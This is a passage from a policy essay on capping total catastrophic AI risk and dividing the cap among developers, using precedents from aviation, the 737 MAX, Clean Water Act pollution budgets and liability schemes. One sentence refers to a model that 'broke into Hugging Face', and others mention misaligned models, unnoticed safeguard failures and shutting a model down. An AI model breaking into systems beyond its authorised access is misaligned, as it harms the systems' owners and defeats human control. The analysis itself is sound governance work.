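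Some people also object on moral grounds that certain hazards are wrong to impose at any probability. But Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, point out that eliminating the risk from advanced AI would mean having no advanced AI and giving up its benefits. Whoever allows development to continue accepts some risk, whether or not they write it down. Koessler and colleagues similarly point out that companies already make this choice implicitly every time they release a model. They add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

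These objections are good reasons not to rely on a number alone. A regulator can combine a ceiling with ALARP, minimum safeguards and outright bans, and can revise the ceiling as evidence and public attitudes change. But without any number, nobody can tell whether the risks accepted in eight separate decisions add up to too much.

### Who should decide

Experts can estimate a risk, but they can't calculate whether it is acceptable. *Recommendations on land use*, a British report about planning near hazardous sites, concludes that decisions on societal risk "necessarily entail political judgements". In Britain, according to the *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, Parliament defines the public's attitude to major industrial hazards, with expert advice and after consulting those who may benefit or suffer. The Health and Safety Executive then regulates the companies.

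Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and found that governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk in all four. Companies must prove they meet it, and every company of the same type in a country faces the same standard. In AI, the companies choose both the level and how to measure it, and governments test models if the developers let them. Behrens and Özcan call this an inversion of normal practice. California's SB 53 has since defined what counts as a catastrophe, but it lets each developer decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

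The companies' main argument for setting the tolerance themselves is that they know their models best. That knowledge helps them estimate the risk, but it gives them no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Governments also have information that companies lack, such as intelligence on potential attackers. Amodei has proposed a regulator like the FAA that could require tests and audits and block or reverse releases. The agreement that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 aimed only to establish voluntary standards.

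A government should also explain the choice openly. When HSE wrote its guidance on nuclear risks, some experts argued that the public couldn't grasp such figures, or that discussing them would lead people to object to things that didn't really bother them. HSE published the guidance anyway because it believed people should have an accurate account of important industrial risks. That argument is stronger for AI because almost everyone is exposed to the risks.

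Because that exposure crosses borders, even a national parliament may not be the right body to set the limit. In nuclear power, international bodies write general standards and each country sets its own limits. France's limit on reactor failure is ten times as strict as the American one, according to Behrens and Özcan, and the difference mostly affects people who live near French or American reactors. With AI, a lenient country exposes people everywhere. If the United States and China each accepted a 0.1% yearly risk from their own developers, everyone in the world would face a yearly risk of about 0.2%.

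## How aviation divides a safety target

Once a government has set a limit on total risk, somebody has to divide that limit into smaller ones that engineers can work to. Aviation regulators have done this since the 1960s, dividing the allowed risk among an aircraft's systems and among the ways two aircraft can collide, rather than among manufacturers.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators began the calculation behind aviation's best-known limit when they certified Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The steps are in an appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe enough. In the last two rows, a "failure condition" is a dangerous state that one or more failures can cause, such as the loss of all control over the tail.

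| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | about 1 per million flight-hours | experience, to the nearest power of ten |
| Share due to aircraft systems | 10% | rough estimate |
| Limit for all systems together | 1 in 10 million | policy choice to do no worse than in the past |
| Catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft | at most 100 | assumption |
| Limit for each failure condition | 1 in a billion | equal shares, for convenience |

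The Concorde standard limited the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions but set no limit for each one. Regulators found that analysing every hazard and adding up the results was "onerous and somewhat impractical", so in their later rules they assumed 100 conditions and gave each an equal share of the total limit. A manufacturer could then show that each condition met its limit without calculating the total.

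The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. Its latest revision, from August 2024, replaced a 1988 version and kept the figure of one in a billion. The FAA writes that its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", and that it has left them unchanged because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. That record supports the one-in-a-billion figure better than the original derivation does.

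Regulators now apply the number to aircraft that nobody had in mind in the 1960s. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's aviation regulator plans to use it for electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas. An air taxi could easily have more or fewer than 100 catastrophic failure conditions.

### Severity classes and fault trees

The one-in-a-billion limit applies only to the FAA's most severe class. Each step up in severity lowers the permitted frequency a hundredfold.

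| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | crew may be unable to cope, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

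Besides limiting the probability of a catastrophe, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause one, with rare exceptions for failures so implausible that no experienced engineer would expect them. The catastrophic class covers a wide range of harm, so a failure that kills two people has the same probability limit as one that kills 300.

Designers start with a list of the aircraft's functions, such as braking or steering. For each one, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and the answer determines the class. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces the failure condition back to the component failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities of failures that could each cause the condition alone, and multiply the probabilities of failures that would have to coincide.

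The FAA gives an example with seven combinations of failures that could each cause the same catastrophe. In one of them, a component that fails once per 10 million flight-hours is dangerous only if a second component has already failed unnoticed. The second fails four times per million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is broken can reach 0.4%. On a flight of 2.5 hours, the chance of both failures is

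(2.5 ÷ 10,000,000) × 0.004 = 1 in a billion.

Adding the other six combinations brings the total to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or 0.9 in a billion per hour. This is just inside the limit, but the design still breaks the FAA's rules, partly because the chance of that hidden failure exceeds a separate limit of 1 in 1,000. Checking the second component every 250 hours would bring that chance within the limit.

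The separate limit is recent. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the earlier rules allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. An advisory group recommended consistent criteria in 2010, which Europe adopted in 2020 and the FAA in 2024. AI safeguards can also fail unnoticed, as Anthropic's biological filters did for 11 months.

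### Dividing the risk of collision

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, uses a "target level of safety" for collisions between aircraft. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a European manual on air navigation, gives the target for aircraft en route as 5 fatal accidents per billion flight-hours in each of three dimensions. Aircraft can lose their planned separation in any of these dimensions: side by side, one behind the other, or one above the other. Together, the three targets allow 15 fatal accidents per billion flight-hours.

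Regulators divide the vertical share again by cause. Technical errors, such as an altimeter that reads slightly wrong, get 2.5 per billion, according to MIDRMA, which monitors airspace safety in the Middle East. MIDRMA separately assesses the total vertical risk, which also includes mistakes by pilots and controllers, such as flying at the wrong height.

Analysts estimate the technical risk with a collision-risk model. In simplified form, and with invented numbers, it works like this:

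1. An aircraft passes others at the next flight level twice an hour.
2. In 5% of these passes, the two aircraft are directly in line, one above the other.
3. The chance that height errors have used up the whole gap between them is 1 in 40 million.

Multiplying the three gives 2.5 accidents per billion flight-hours, exactly the technical limit.

Regulators used this kind of model to approve closer spacing. Aircraft above 29,000 feet once flew 2,000 feet apart vertically because altimeters are less accurate at high altitude. In 1997 aircraft over the North Atlantic began to fly 1,000 feet apart, and other regions followed. With a smaller gap, smaller errors can cause a collision, so regulators admitted only aircraft that could hold their height accurately enough to keep the modelled risk within the target.

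The approval requires airlines to have the height-keeping of a sample of their aircraft measured regularly, and regional agencies to recalculate the risk as traffic changes. For example, BOBASMA, which monitors airspace around India, reported an assessment for 2023 of the routes over the Bay of Bengal, the Arabian Sea and the Indian Ocean. The Airports Authority of India and the Indian Statistical Institute carried it out to confirm that the risk was still below 5 fatal accidents per billion flight-hours. Analysts can't confirm this by counting collisions, because at that rate they would expect only one fatal accident in 200 million flight-hours, so they measure traffic and navigation errors instead.

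Crowding makes each flight riskier in this model. If twice as many aircraft used the same airspace, each would pass others four times an hour instead of twice, and the technical risk would rise to 5 per billion, double the limit. Regulators would then have to demand better height-keeping or restrict traffic.

These collision targets are not shares of one overall limit for aviation. The European manual reports "many gaps and inconsistencies" across every type of accident, including runway collisions and crashes into terrain.

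### What the limits leave uncontrolled

The FAA intends that a catastrophic failure condition should never occur during the life of all aircraft of a given type. Suppose a type has 1,000 aircraft, each of which flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A condition at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour has about a 6% chance of ever occurring in that fleet, which fits the intention fairly well. But if the aircraft has 100 conditions at that limit, the expected number of catastrophes is six. With 300 conditions, it is 18.

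The safety record suggests that most conditions are well below their limits, but the rules don't guarantee it. The FAA may also accept a calculated probability of three in a billion, because component data are too imprecise to distinguish it from one in a billion. If a manufacturer used that allowance for every condition, the total would triple.

Dependence between components can make a catastrophe much more likely. Suppose two components each fail once per 100,000 hours, and a catastrophe requires both to fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, a catastrophe would happen about once in 10 billion hours. If 1% of each component's failures come from a cause that disables both, it would happen about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times as often as the limit allows. The FAA therefore requires manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as fires, maintenance errors and sensors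 that feed several systems. Dependence between failure conditions matters less because, as with the developers' risks, it can't raise the total risk above the sum of the individual risks.

All these limits are rates, so the permitted number of accidents grows with traffic. At 5 per billion flight-hours, 50 million hours of flying a year would allow one fatal accident every four years in each dimension, and 100 million hours would allow one every two years. Passengers might reasonably accept that, since each flight is as safe as before and more people benefit. People who never use AI would have less reason to accept a risk that grows with its use, which is another argument for setting AI limits per firm-year rather than per hour.

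The one-in-a-billion limit also covers only the tenth of accidents that regulators attributed to aircraft systems. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors. If a warning is easy to recognise and the required response isn't too demanding, analysts may assume that the crew responds correctly, which in effect gives human error a probability of zero.

### How the 737 MAX ended up in the wrong class

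Boeing relied on that kind of assumption for the 737 MAX. The aircraft has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward, which made the controls feel too light in some unusual manoeuvres (FAA, 2022). Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used only one of these sensors at a time.

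Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Boeing reasoned that pilots would quickly notice the movement and correct it. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor. In a real aircraft, that fault would also shake the captain's control column and trigger warnings about airspeed and altitude.

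The classification determined how much analysis Boeing had to do. AirInsight, an aviation news site, reproduces a finding that a "major" rating did not require a fault tree or a systematic study of how each component could fail. Only the two higher classes required them. Such a study could have shown that the single sensor was a weak point.

The sensor's failure rate was a secondary problem. Earlier 737s had 25 false stall warnings, mostly from faulty sensors, in more than 240 million flight-hours, or about one per 10 million hours. That is a hundredth of the rate allowed for a "major" failure, but still a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic one. If the failure had been classed as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design regardless of the sensor's failure rate.

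Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, increasing how far it could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Boeing reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left the classification unchanged. Gates, Miletich and colleagues, reporters at the Seattle Times, found that the safety analysis understated how far MCAS could move the tail and failed to account for its ability to reset and act again each time the pilot responded. Boeing had rated the hazard "major" for normal flight and "hazardous" for more extreme conditions, while the reporters describe the rating as "hazardous".

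In October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, but they had needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. Boeing had assumed in its analysis that pilots would respond within three seconds. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157 people.

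The fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the first crash. At the limit for a "major" failure, it could have had five unintended activations by then. At the limit for a "catastrophic" failure, the chance of even one would have been 1 in 2,000.

The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the nose is too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. While reviewing the changes, Boeing and the FAA found another unlikely computer fault that pilots would have had to correct in time. Boeing added a monitor that stops the fault automatically.

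The NTSB asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and thought that suitable research probably already existed. The FAA's 2024 guidance still rejects numerical estimates of crew error, but it tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. An AI developer that relies on staff to notice an alert and shut a model down should consider the same possibilities. AI developers can also underrate a hazard, as OpenAI did with the model that broke into Hugging Face. If a developer puts a model in too low a class, calculating the model's share of the risk precisely won't help.

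### Why the method works in aviation

Manufacturers can't sell an airliner until a regulator has approved it. To sell in both the United States and Europe, a company must satisfy both regulators, which have aligned most of their rules. AI developers face no comparable approval, and those in different countries follow different rules. Approval doesn't guarantee safety, though, since the FAA had accepted Boeing's classification of MCAS.

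Aircraft designs also change slowly, and a manufacturer that modifies one has to assess how the change affects the earlier safety analysis. AI developers release new models several times a year, and nobody can list everything a model might do the way engineers list the functions of a braking system. Complex aircraft software poses a similar difficulty. The FAA accepts that testing it exhaustively may be impossible, and asks for a more rigorous development process when the possible harm is more severe. It reserves its numerical limits for "statistically controllable" hazards, such as components that fail at a known rate. MCAS did what its designers had specified when it received a false reading, so no failure rate for the software would have revealed the danger. A misaligned AI model is more like a design error than a worn-out part, so the FAA's rules for software are a better precedent than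 its one-in-a-billion limit.

Decades of flying have produced data on how often aircraft components fail and some evidence that aviation's safety limits are strict enough. AI has no comparable record, and developers replace each model before they have much experience with it.

Regulators can also stop a dangerous aircraft from flying. Authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash, and the FAA let it return only after approving the redesign and new pilot training. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so withdrawing the model can't correct a mistake in its original assessment.

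## Dividing a collective tolerance among AI developers

Aviation regulators divide a limit among the systems of one aircraft, and a single manufacturer has to meet all the resulting limits. An AI regulator would have to divide its limit among rival companies that each want a larger share.

Suppose a government caps the combined risk from all frontier developers at 1 in 10,000 a year. It reserves 20% of this as a safety margin and another 20% for companies that enter the market later.

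| Illustrative division | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | 100 in a million |
| Safety margin (20%) | 20 in a million |
| Reserve for later entrants (20%) | 20 in a million |
| Left for the eight developers | 60 in a million |
| Equal share for each developer | 7.5 in a million |

Each share is 7.5 in a million a year, or about 1 in 133,000. The eight developers had each chosen 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million, so any one of them would reach ten times the whole ceiling. To get down to its share, each has to cut its risk by more than 99%. In the earlier biological example, a developer relying only on safeguards would have to lower their failure rate from 20% to 0.15%.

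If every developer stays within its share, their separate risks can't add up to more than 60 in a million, however closely their failures are connected. The margin has to cover everything else, such as attacks that combine two developers' models. In the earlier estimate of the total, those attacks added about an eighth as much risk as the developers did separately. At that ratio, the attacks would take up 7.5 in a million of the margin and leave 12.5 in a million for mistakes in the estimates.

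The margin of 12.5 would be gone if the developers' true risks were about 20% higher than they thought, and a shared assumption about attackers could easily be wrong by a factor of three. To withstand an error that large, the government would need a margin of about two-thirds of the ceiling.

### How American law divides the pollution in a river

The closest working precedent comes from the Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution since 1972. If ordinary controls on polluters leave a river too dirty for its intended use, the state must calculate a "total maximum daily load", the most of a given pollutant that can enter the river while the water still meets the standard. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the calculation or replaces it with its own. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* gives the formula:

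TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

The wasteload allocations (WLA) are shares for "point sources", such as the drainpipe of a sewage works. The load allocations (LA) cover natural pollution and "nonpoint sources", such as farms and roads, from which rain washes pollutants into the water. MOS is a margin of safety. Regulators write each point source's share into its permit. Some plans also hold a reserve. For example, a plan to limit the temperature of the Columbia and lower Snake rivers has a reserve that new facilities can draw on, as can existing ones that need a larger share (Merz, Loboy and Fricke, 2025, *Accessing and Tracking Reserve Capacity and WLAs*).

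An earlier plan for the Columbia shows how regulators can derive a set of limits from a level of risk. In the late 1980s, scientists found dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, in fish downstream of pulp and paper mills. The states' standards allowed 0.013 parts of dioxin per quadrillion parts of water. EPA calculated that at this level, someone who ate 6.5 grams of the river's fish every day for life would face a risk of at most one in a million. Its 1991 plan in effect required the mills to cut their combined dioxin output by 95%.

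Environmental groups and the mills both sued, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Dioxin/Organochlorine Center v. Clarke* (1995). The environmental groups argued that some people ate far more fish, perhaps 150 grams a day, which could raise their risk to 23 in a million. EPA replied that much of this fish would be salmon and trout, which spend little time in the river, and that courts had accepted risks that high before. The mills argued that EPA should have tried less burdensome, technology-based limits first. The court rejected both challenges. It also observed that the mills' limit was the lowest measurable level of dioxin, so a stricter limit would probably have been unenforceable. An AI regulator would have the same problem from the start, because nobody can measure a risk of 7.5 in a million.

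A later dispute was about who may divide the total. In 2010 EPA set limits on nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment for Chesapeake Bay. Farming and house-building associations claimed that EPA could publish only the total. The Third Circuit's *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2015) upheld EPA's whole plan, including the shares. Courthouse News reports that the court objected that under the associations' reading only point sources would have to meet the standards. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2016, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*. A law on AI could avoid years of litigation by stating explicitly that the regulator may set both the total and the shares.

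The regulator also has to tell each company what its share requires. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down permit terms that made the city responsible for the quality of the water it discharged into without saying what it had to do. One reason was that EPA's approach had no fair way to divide responsibility among several polluters. Before 1972, officials had worked backwards from dirty water to find the polluter responsible, which was part of why the old law failed. If an AI regulator merely told developers not to contribute to a breach of the collective tolerance, it would have to work backwards from a catastrophe to find the developer responsible.

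The American system has been slow. States and EPA largely ignored this part of the law until lawsuits forced them to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*. The GAO, Congress's audit office, later surveyed state officials on 191 long-established plans and had experts review 25 such plans. It recommended that EPA require more in each plan and that Congress reconsider how the law deals with nonpoint pollution. EPA agreed that the plans needed more but did not agree to issue new rules.

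### What each rule would reward

The Clean Water Act doesn't prescribe how to divide the total. *Allocations*, an archived EPA guide, mentions a list of 19 methods and accepts any reasonable one that meets the water standards. It encourages regulators to consider cost and fairness, including how much each source contributes, whether small polluters can afford the cuts, and what each has already done. For AI, the main candidates are these:

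| Basis for the shares | What it encourages | Who gains | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | staying independent, since two companies that merge lose a share | small developers | splitting into nominally separate companies |
| Computing power | training larger models | companies with the most chips | running computers just to raise the count |
| Users | rapid growth | free consumer chatbots | giving away accounts and counting inactive ones |
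| Revenue | selling more | established companies with paying customers | booking other products' sales as AI revenue |
| Capability | building more powerful models | the leading developers | training models for the chosen tests |
| Social benefit | useful work such as medical research | companies that the judges favour | exaggerated promises and lobbying |
| Cost of reducing risk | neglecting cheaper safeguards | developers whose risks are expensive to cut | overstating costs |
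| Auctioned or tradable permits | cutting risk wherever that costs less than a permit | rich companies and those that can cut risk cheaply | low risk estimates, or hoarding permits to keep rivals out |

Computing power is the easiest of these to check. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, can be measured before training starts, is hard to disguise and can be verified by outsiders. It also correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. But Koessler and colleagues call it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", and a less direct one than capability. Giving the largest shares of the tolerance to the companies with the most computing power would also let the developers of the most powerful models run the most risk.

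A government might instead require the same percentage cut from every developer, but this would leave a smaller allowance for any developer that had already reduced its risk. Suppose one of the eight developers had halved its risk to 0.05% before the rule came in. If the total had to fall to 60 in a million, that developer would be allowed 4 in a million, and each of the other seven would be allowed 8. Any company that expected such a rule would have a reason to delay improving its safeguards.

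Equal shares are probably the best starting point, because the regulator needs no data on revenue or users and no company gets a larger allowance by growing. A developer with fairly weak models may not need its whole share, and the unused part should then go back to the regulator. The regulator also has to treat affiliated companies as one developer.

### The example under two other rules

The next table divides the same tolerance of 60 in a million among developers according to computing power and according to the cost of reducing risk. The computing power and cost figures are invented.

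| Basis for the shares | Developers | Share for each |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | all eight | 7.5 in a million |
| Computing power | two with 25% of the total each | 15 in a million |
| | two with 15% each | 9 in a million |
| | four with 5% each | 3 in a million |
| Cost of reducing risk | four that pay $10 million a year to halve their risk | 3.75 in a million |
| | four that pay $30 million a year to halve it | 11.25 in a million |

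If one of the largest developers doubled its computing power, its share of the collective tolerance would rise from 15 to 24 in a million. Every other developer's share would fall by a fifth, even though none of them had changed anything. They could recover the loss by buying more chips, so the rule would intensify the race among developers.

The cost rule minimizes the total cost of reaching the ceiling. If each halving of a developer's risk costs that developer a fixed amount, the cheapest division gives each developer a share of the ceiling proportional to that amount. Cutting risk from 1,000 to 7.5 in a million takes about seven halvings. The eight developers would spend a total of about $1.13 billion a year with equal shares and about $1.10 billion with the cheapest division. The saving is less than 3% because every developer must make nearly the same deep cuts either way.

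Trading leads to the same division without the regulator having to know any developer's costs. The eight developers start with equal shares. One with low costs spends $10 million to halve its risk once more and sells half its share for about $14 million to a developer with high costs. The purchase saves the buyer more than $17 million in spending on safeguards. Both gain, and the total stays at 60 in a million.

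But the total stays there only if the seller has really halved its risk. If all four sellers falsely claimed to have done so, the true total would rise by 15 in a million, more than the 12.5 in a million left in the margin for errors. A saving of less than 3% is not worth that risk.

Even without trading, the regulator has to decide how to combine uncertain estimates. *A Review of Wasteload Allocation Procedures*, by NCASI, a research body for the paper industry, argues that neighbouring polluters can each have a slightly larger share without becoming more likely to exceed the combined limit. The same reasoning would apply to AI if a regulator compared the 95th percentile of each developer's risk estimate with its share. If the errors in the estimates were independent, all eight developers' risks would be unlikely to reach their 95th percentiles at once, so the regulator could relax each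 share a little. But the estimates rely on many of the same guesses about attackers, so their errors would tend to go in the same direction.

### What people have proposed for AI

No government has set a ceiling on catastrophic AI risk and divided it among developers. The closest proposal limits computing power instead of the probability of catastrophe. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) suggests that a regulator cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers can trade. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak ones would need more permits for the same amount of computing power. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system. Permit auctions would fund auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them.

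The model for this is the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first, and the price collapsed. They later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47%. Christoph acknowledges that computing is not the same as harm and that developers might split training runs to stay below the thresholds.

The risk weights matter more than the cap on computing. If evaluators decided that every developer's safeguards had become twice as good, each developer would need half as many permits per unit of computing, and the industry could do twice as much training. Total risk would stay the same only if the safeguards really had become twice as good. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also applies the idea to AI, but it aims for efficiency, wider access and sustainability rather than preventing catastrophes.

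Other proposals for risk budgets stay inside one system or company. CENTRY, a method for continually estimating the risk of an AI system in use, divides a system's budget among its data, its hardware and its models. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, write the budget as

B = B⁽ᴰ⁾ + B⁽ᴴ⁾ + B⁽ᴹ⁾

and require the three estimated risks to add up to no more than B. This lets the hardware exceed its part if the data stay far enough below theirs. That makes sense within one company, but a regulator who checked only the industry's total would let one reckless developer use up what seven careful ones had saved. Banerjee and Raju say their three-way split is for diagnosis and doesn't imply that the causes are independent. Someone still has to decide how large B should be.

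*Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an online framework, borrows from finance, nuclear safety and economics. Banks, for example, use a formula known as Euler allocation:

contribution of an investment = its size × how fast total risk rises as it grows

For suitable measures of risk, the contributions add up to the total. The framework also mentions the Shapley value, which averages the risk each participant adds across every possible order of arrival. In the earlier example of three developers that were each very likely to cause doom, each could claim to be the last to arrive, adding only 2.88 percentage points of risk. The Shapley value instead assigns each of them 29.76 points, the average of what the first, second and third arrivals add, and the three shares add up to the full 89.28.

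The framework describes verification as the weakest part of AI safety and proposes payments that reward companies for reporting their risks truthfully. It also notes that the methods banks used to divide risk had notable failures in 2008.

### Dividing the bill instead of the risk

Other proposals would set no limit on each developer's risk but would make the industry share the cost of a catastrophe. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, starts from the problem that no AI company could pay for the worst harm it might cause. For comparison, Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether developers could survive a bill of about $20 billion, roughly what insurers could feasibly cover. A company has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay.

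Under Friedman's scheme, the other developers would pay whatever the responsible one couldn't, in proportion to how risky each was. A formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue would approximate riskiness. American banks similarly pay for deposit insurance according to their finances and risks. Suppose one of the eight developers caused $100 billion in damage and could pay only $30 billion. If the other seven were equally risky, each would owe $10 billion. If one of them had halved its riskiness, it would owe $5.4 billion and the other six would owe $10.8 billion each.

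A developer that doubles its computing power therefore gets a larger share of the risk allowance in a scheme that divides one, but pays a larger share of the bill under Friedman's rule.

Developers would also have a reason to watch each other, and could agree to audits or share safety techniques. Friedman argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that companies are better placed to do this than slow-moving regulators. But the incentive weakens as the industry gets safer. If each developer had a 0.1% chance of causing that $100 billion catastrophe, each would expect to pay about $70 million a year for the others' failures. At 7.5 in a million, each would expect to pay about $0.5 million. Liability could therefore encourage large safety improvements, but it would do little to keep developers at the ceiling. Payments would also be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

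Sharing the cost could also make a company careless. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only once the responsible company has run out of money. He would allow exceptions, for instance if the company was about to make an important advance in safety, but it would then have to repay its rivals over time. He also concedes that the scheme fails if courts rarely hold developers liable.

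The US nuclear industry already shares the cost of accidents. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the industry collectively covers the next $13 billion, and the government provides a backstop beyond that. Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. The mutual could set common standards and pay for safety research that no single company would fund.

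*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, through which a developer would pay outside investors a high yearly return for putting money into a protected fund. If a defined AI disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. The developer's payments would depend on an independent rating of its safety.

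Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of the fund a year and demand another four to six times that amount because the risk is so hard to judge. Developers would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. In AI Frontiers, they estimate that five large developers paying $10 million each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, which might grow to several billion dollars. The initial fund would cover at most half of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as a catastrophe in California.

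Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, it would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. Trout and colleagues are more sceptical, because outside investors know far less than the developers, and issuing a bond first requires a costly assessment. Investors might also stay away simply because they couldn't understand the product.

### Objections to giving each developer a share

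A company given an official share of the risk could treat that share as permission to create that much risk. The Clean Water Act comes close to giving polluters such permission, because its "permit shield" treats a polluter that obeys its permit as complying with the law. People who never agreed to the risk could reasonably object to giving AI developers the same protection.

But developers already expose the public to risk without anyone's permission, and in the example each developer's share is less than a hundredth of the risk it had allowed itself. A government can also write the law so that a share gives no protection from lawsuits, can be revoked, and doesn't excuse a developer from making any further improvement that is reasonably practicable. With those conditions, this objection is much stronger against tradable permits than against shares, because a company that has paid for a permit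 will expect to use it.

**Risk estimates are too imprecise to support trading.** In the biological example, the high end of the range for one developer's risk was more than 600 times the low end. A regulator can't tell from such an estimate whether the developer is within a share of 7.5 in a million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a policy framework that OpenAI had presented to lawmakers. It found that most of the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessment bodies the framework depended on did not exist yet.

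Christoph replies that imperfect pricing has worked better than none in carbon markets and banking. The comparison with carbon is weak because inspectors can measure emissions directly, unlike catastrophic risk. A better answer is to use the shares without trading them, and to turn each one into testable requirements. For example, to be 95% confident that safeguards fail no more than 0.15% of the time, testers would need about 2,000 independent attempts without a success. That is feasible, although testers would learn little about attacks they hadn't thought of. The regulator would use each share to decide how demanding the tests should be, and could make them stricter if the underlying risk estimate turned out to be too low.

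This division would protect incumbents. The eight existing developers would receive a combined risk allowance of 60 in a million for free. At the price in the trading example, each one's share would be worth about $29 million a year, while a newcomer would have to depend on the reserve. Incumbents could also use shared liability to impose expensive standards on smaller rivals. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would probably survive competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. An exemption that broad would need close supervision.

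Auctions would make incumbents pay, but the richest companies could outbid everyone else. A simpler remedy is to give out shares for only a year or two at a time, with no right to renewal, and to recalculate them as companies enter and leave. The drawback is that existing developers would have less certainty when they plan large investments, but permanent shares would make it much harder to lower the ceiling later.

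## New developers, open-weight models and a fixed total

The illustrative division reserves 20 in a million for newcomers. A ninth and a tenth developer can each take a share of 7.5, which leaves 5. If the regulator also gives an eleventh developer 7.5, the permitted total is 102.5 in a million, over the ceiling of 100. The regulator has four ways to respond.

| Illustrative response to an eleventh developer | Share for each developer | Permitted total, including the margin | Who bears the cost |
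|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink every share | 7.3 in a million | 100 in a million | the ten existing developers |
| Refuse entry | 7.5 for the existing ten | 95 in a million | the newcomer and its would-be customers |
| Make the newcomer buy the missing 2.5 | 7.5 for the newcomer, 7.25 on average for the others | 100 in a million | the newcomer |
| Raise the ceiling | 7.5 in a million | 102.5 in a million | the public |

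Shrinking the shares is cheap at first. Each existing developer has to cut its risk by another 3%, which would cost it $0.4 million to $1.3 million a year at the prices in the earlier example. But whenever the number of developers doubles, each of them has to halve its risk. With 22 developers, the share would be 3.6 in a million. In the biological example, testers would then need about 4,000 attempts without a success, instead of 2,000, to show that a company's safeguards were good enough.

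Refusing entry keeps the total down, but it would exclude even a newcomer that could operate at a tenth of the usual risk, and the existing companies would face less competition. The regulator could offer the newcomer the remaining 5 in a million, but a young company would then have to meet a stricter standard than its established rivals.

If the newcomer had to buy the missing 2.5, it would pay about $10 million a year to companies that got their shares for free. As with any trade in shares, the regulator would have to trust the sellers' risk estimates.

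If the ceiling is raised by 2.5 for one newcomer, the next could ask for the same treatment. With 20 developers, the permitted total would be 170 in a million. The ceiling would have become a limit per developer, much as HSE's figure for Canvey Island became a limit per site.

Shrinking each developer's share seems the fairest response while newcomers are few, especially if shares last only a year or two and developers know that the next ones may be smaller. This can't continue indefinitely, because the shares would eventually be too small for any test to confirm that a developer was within its own.

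### One dose limit for many sources

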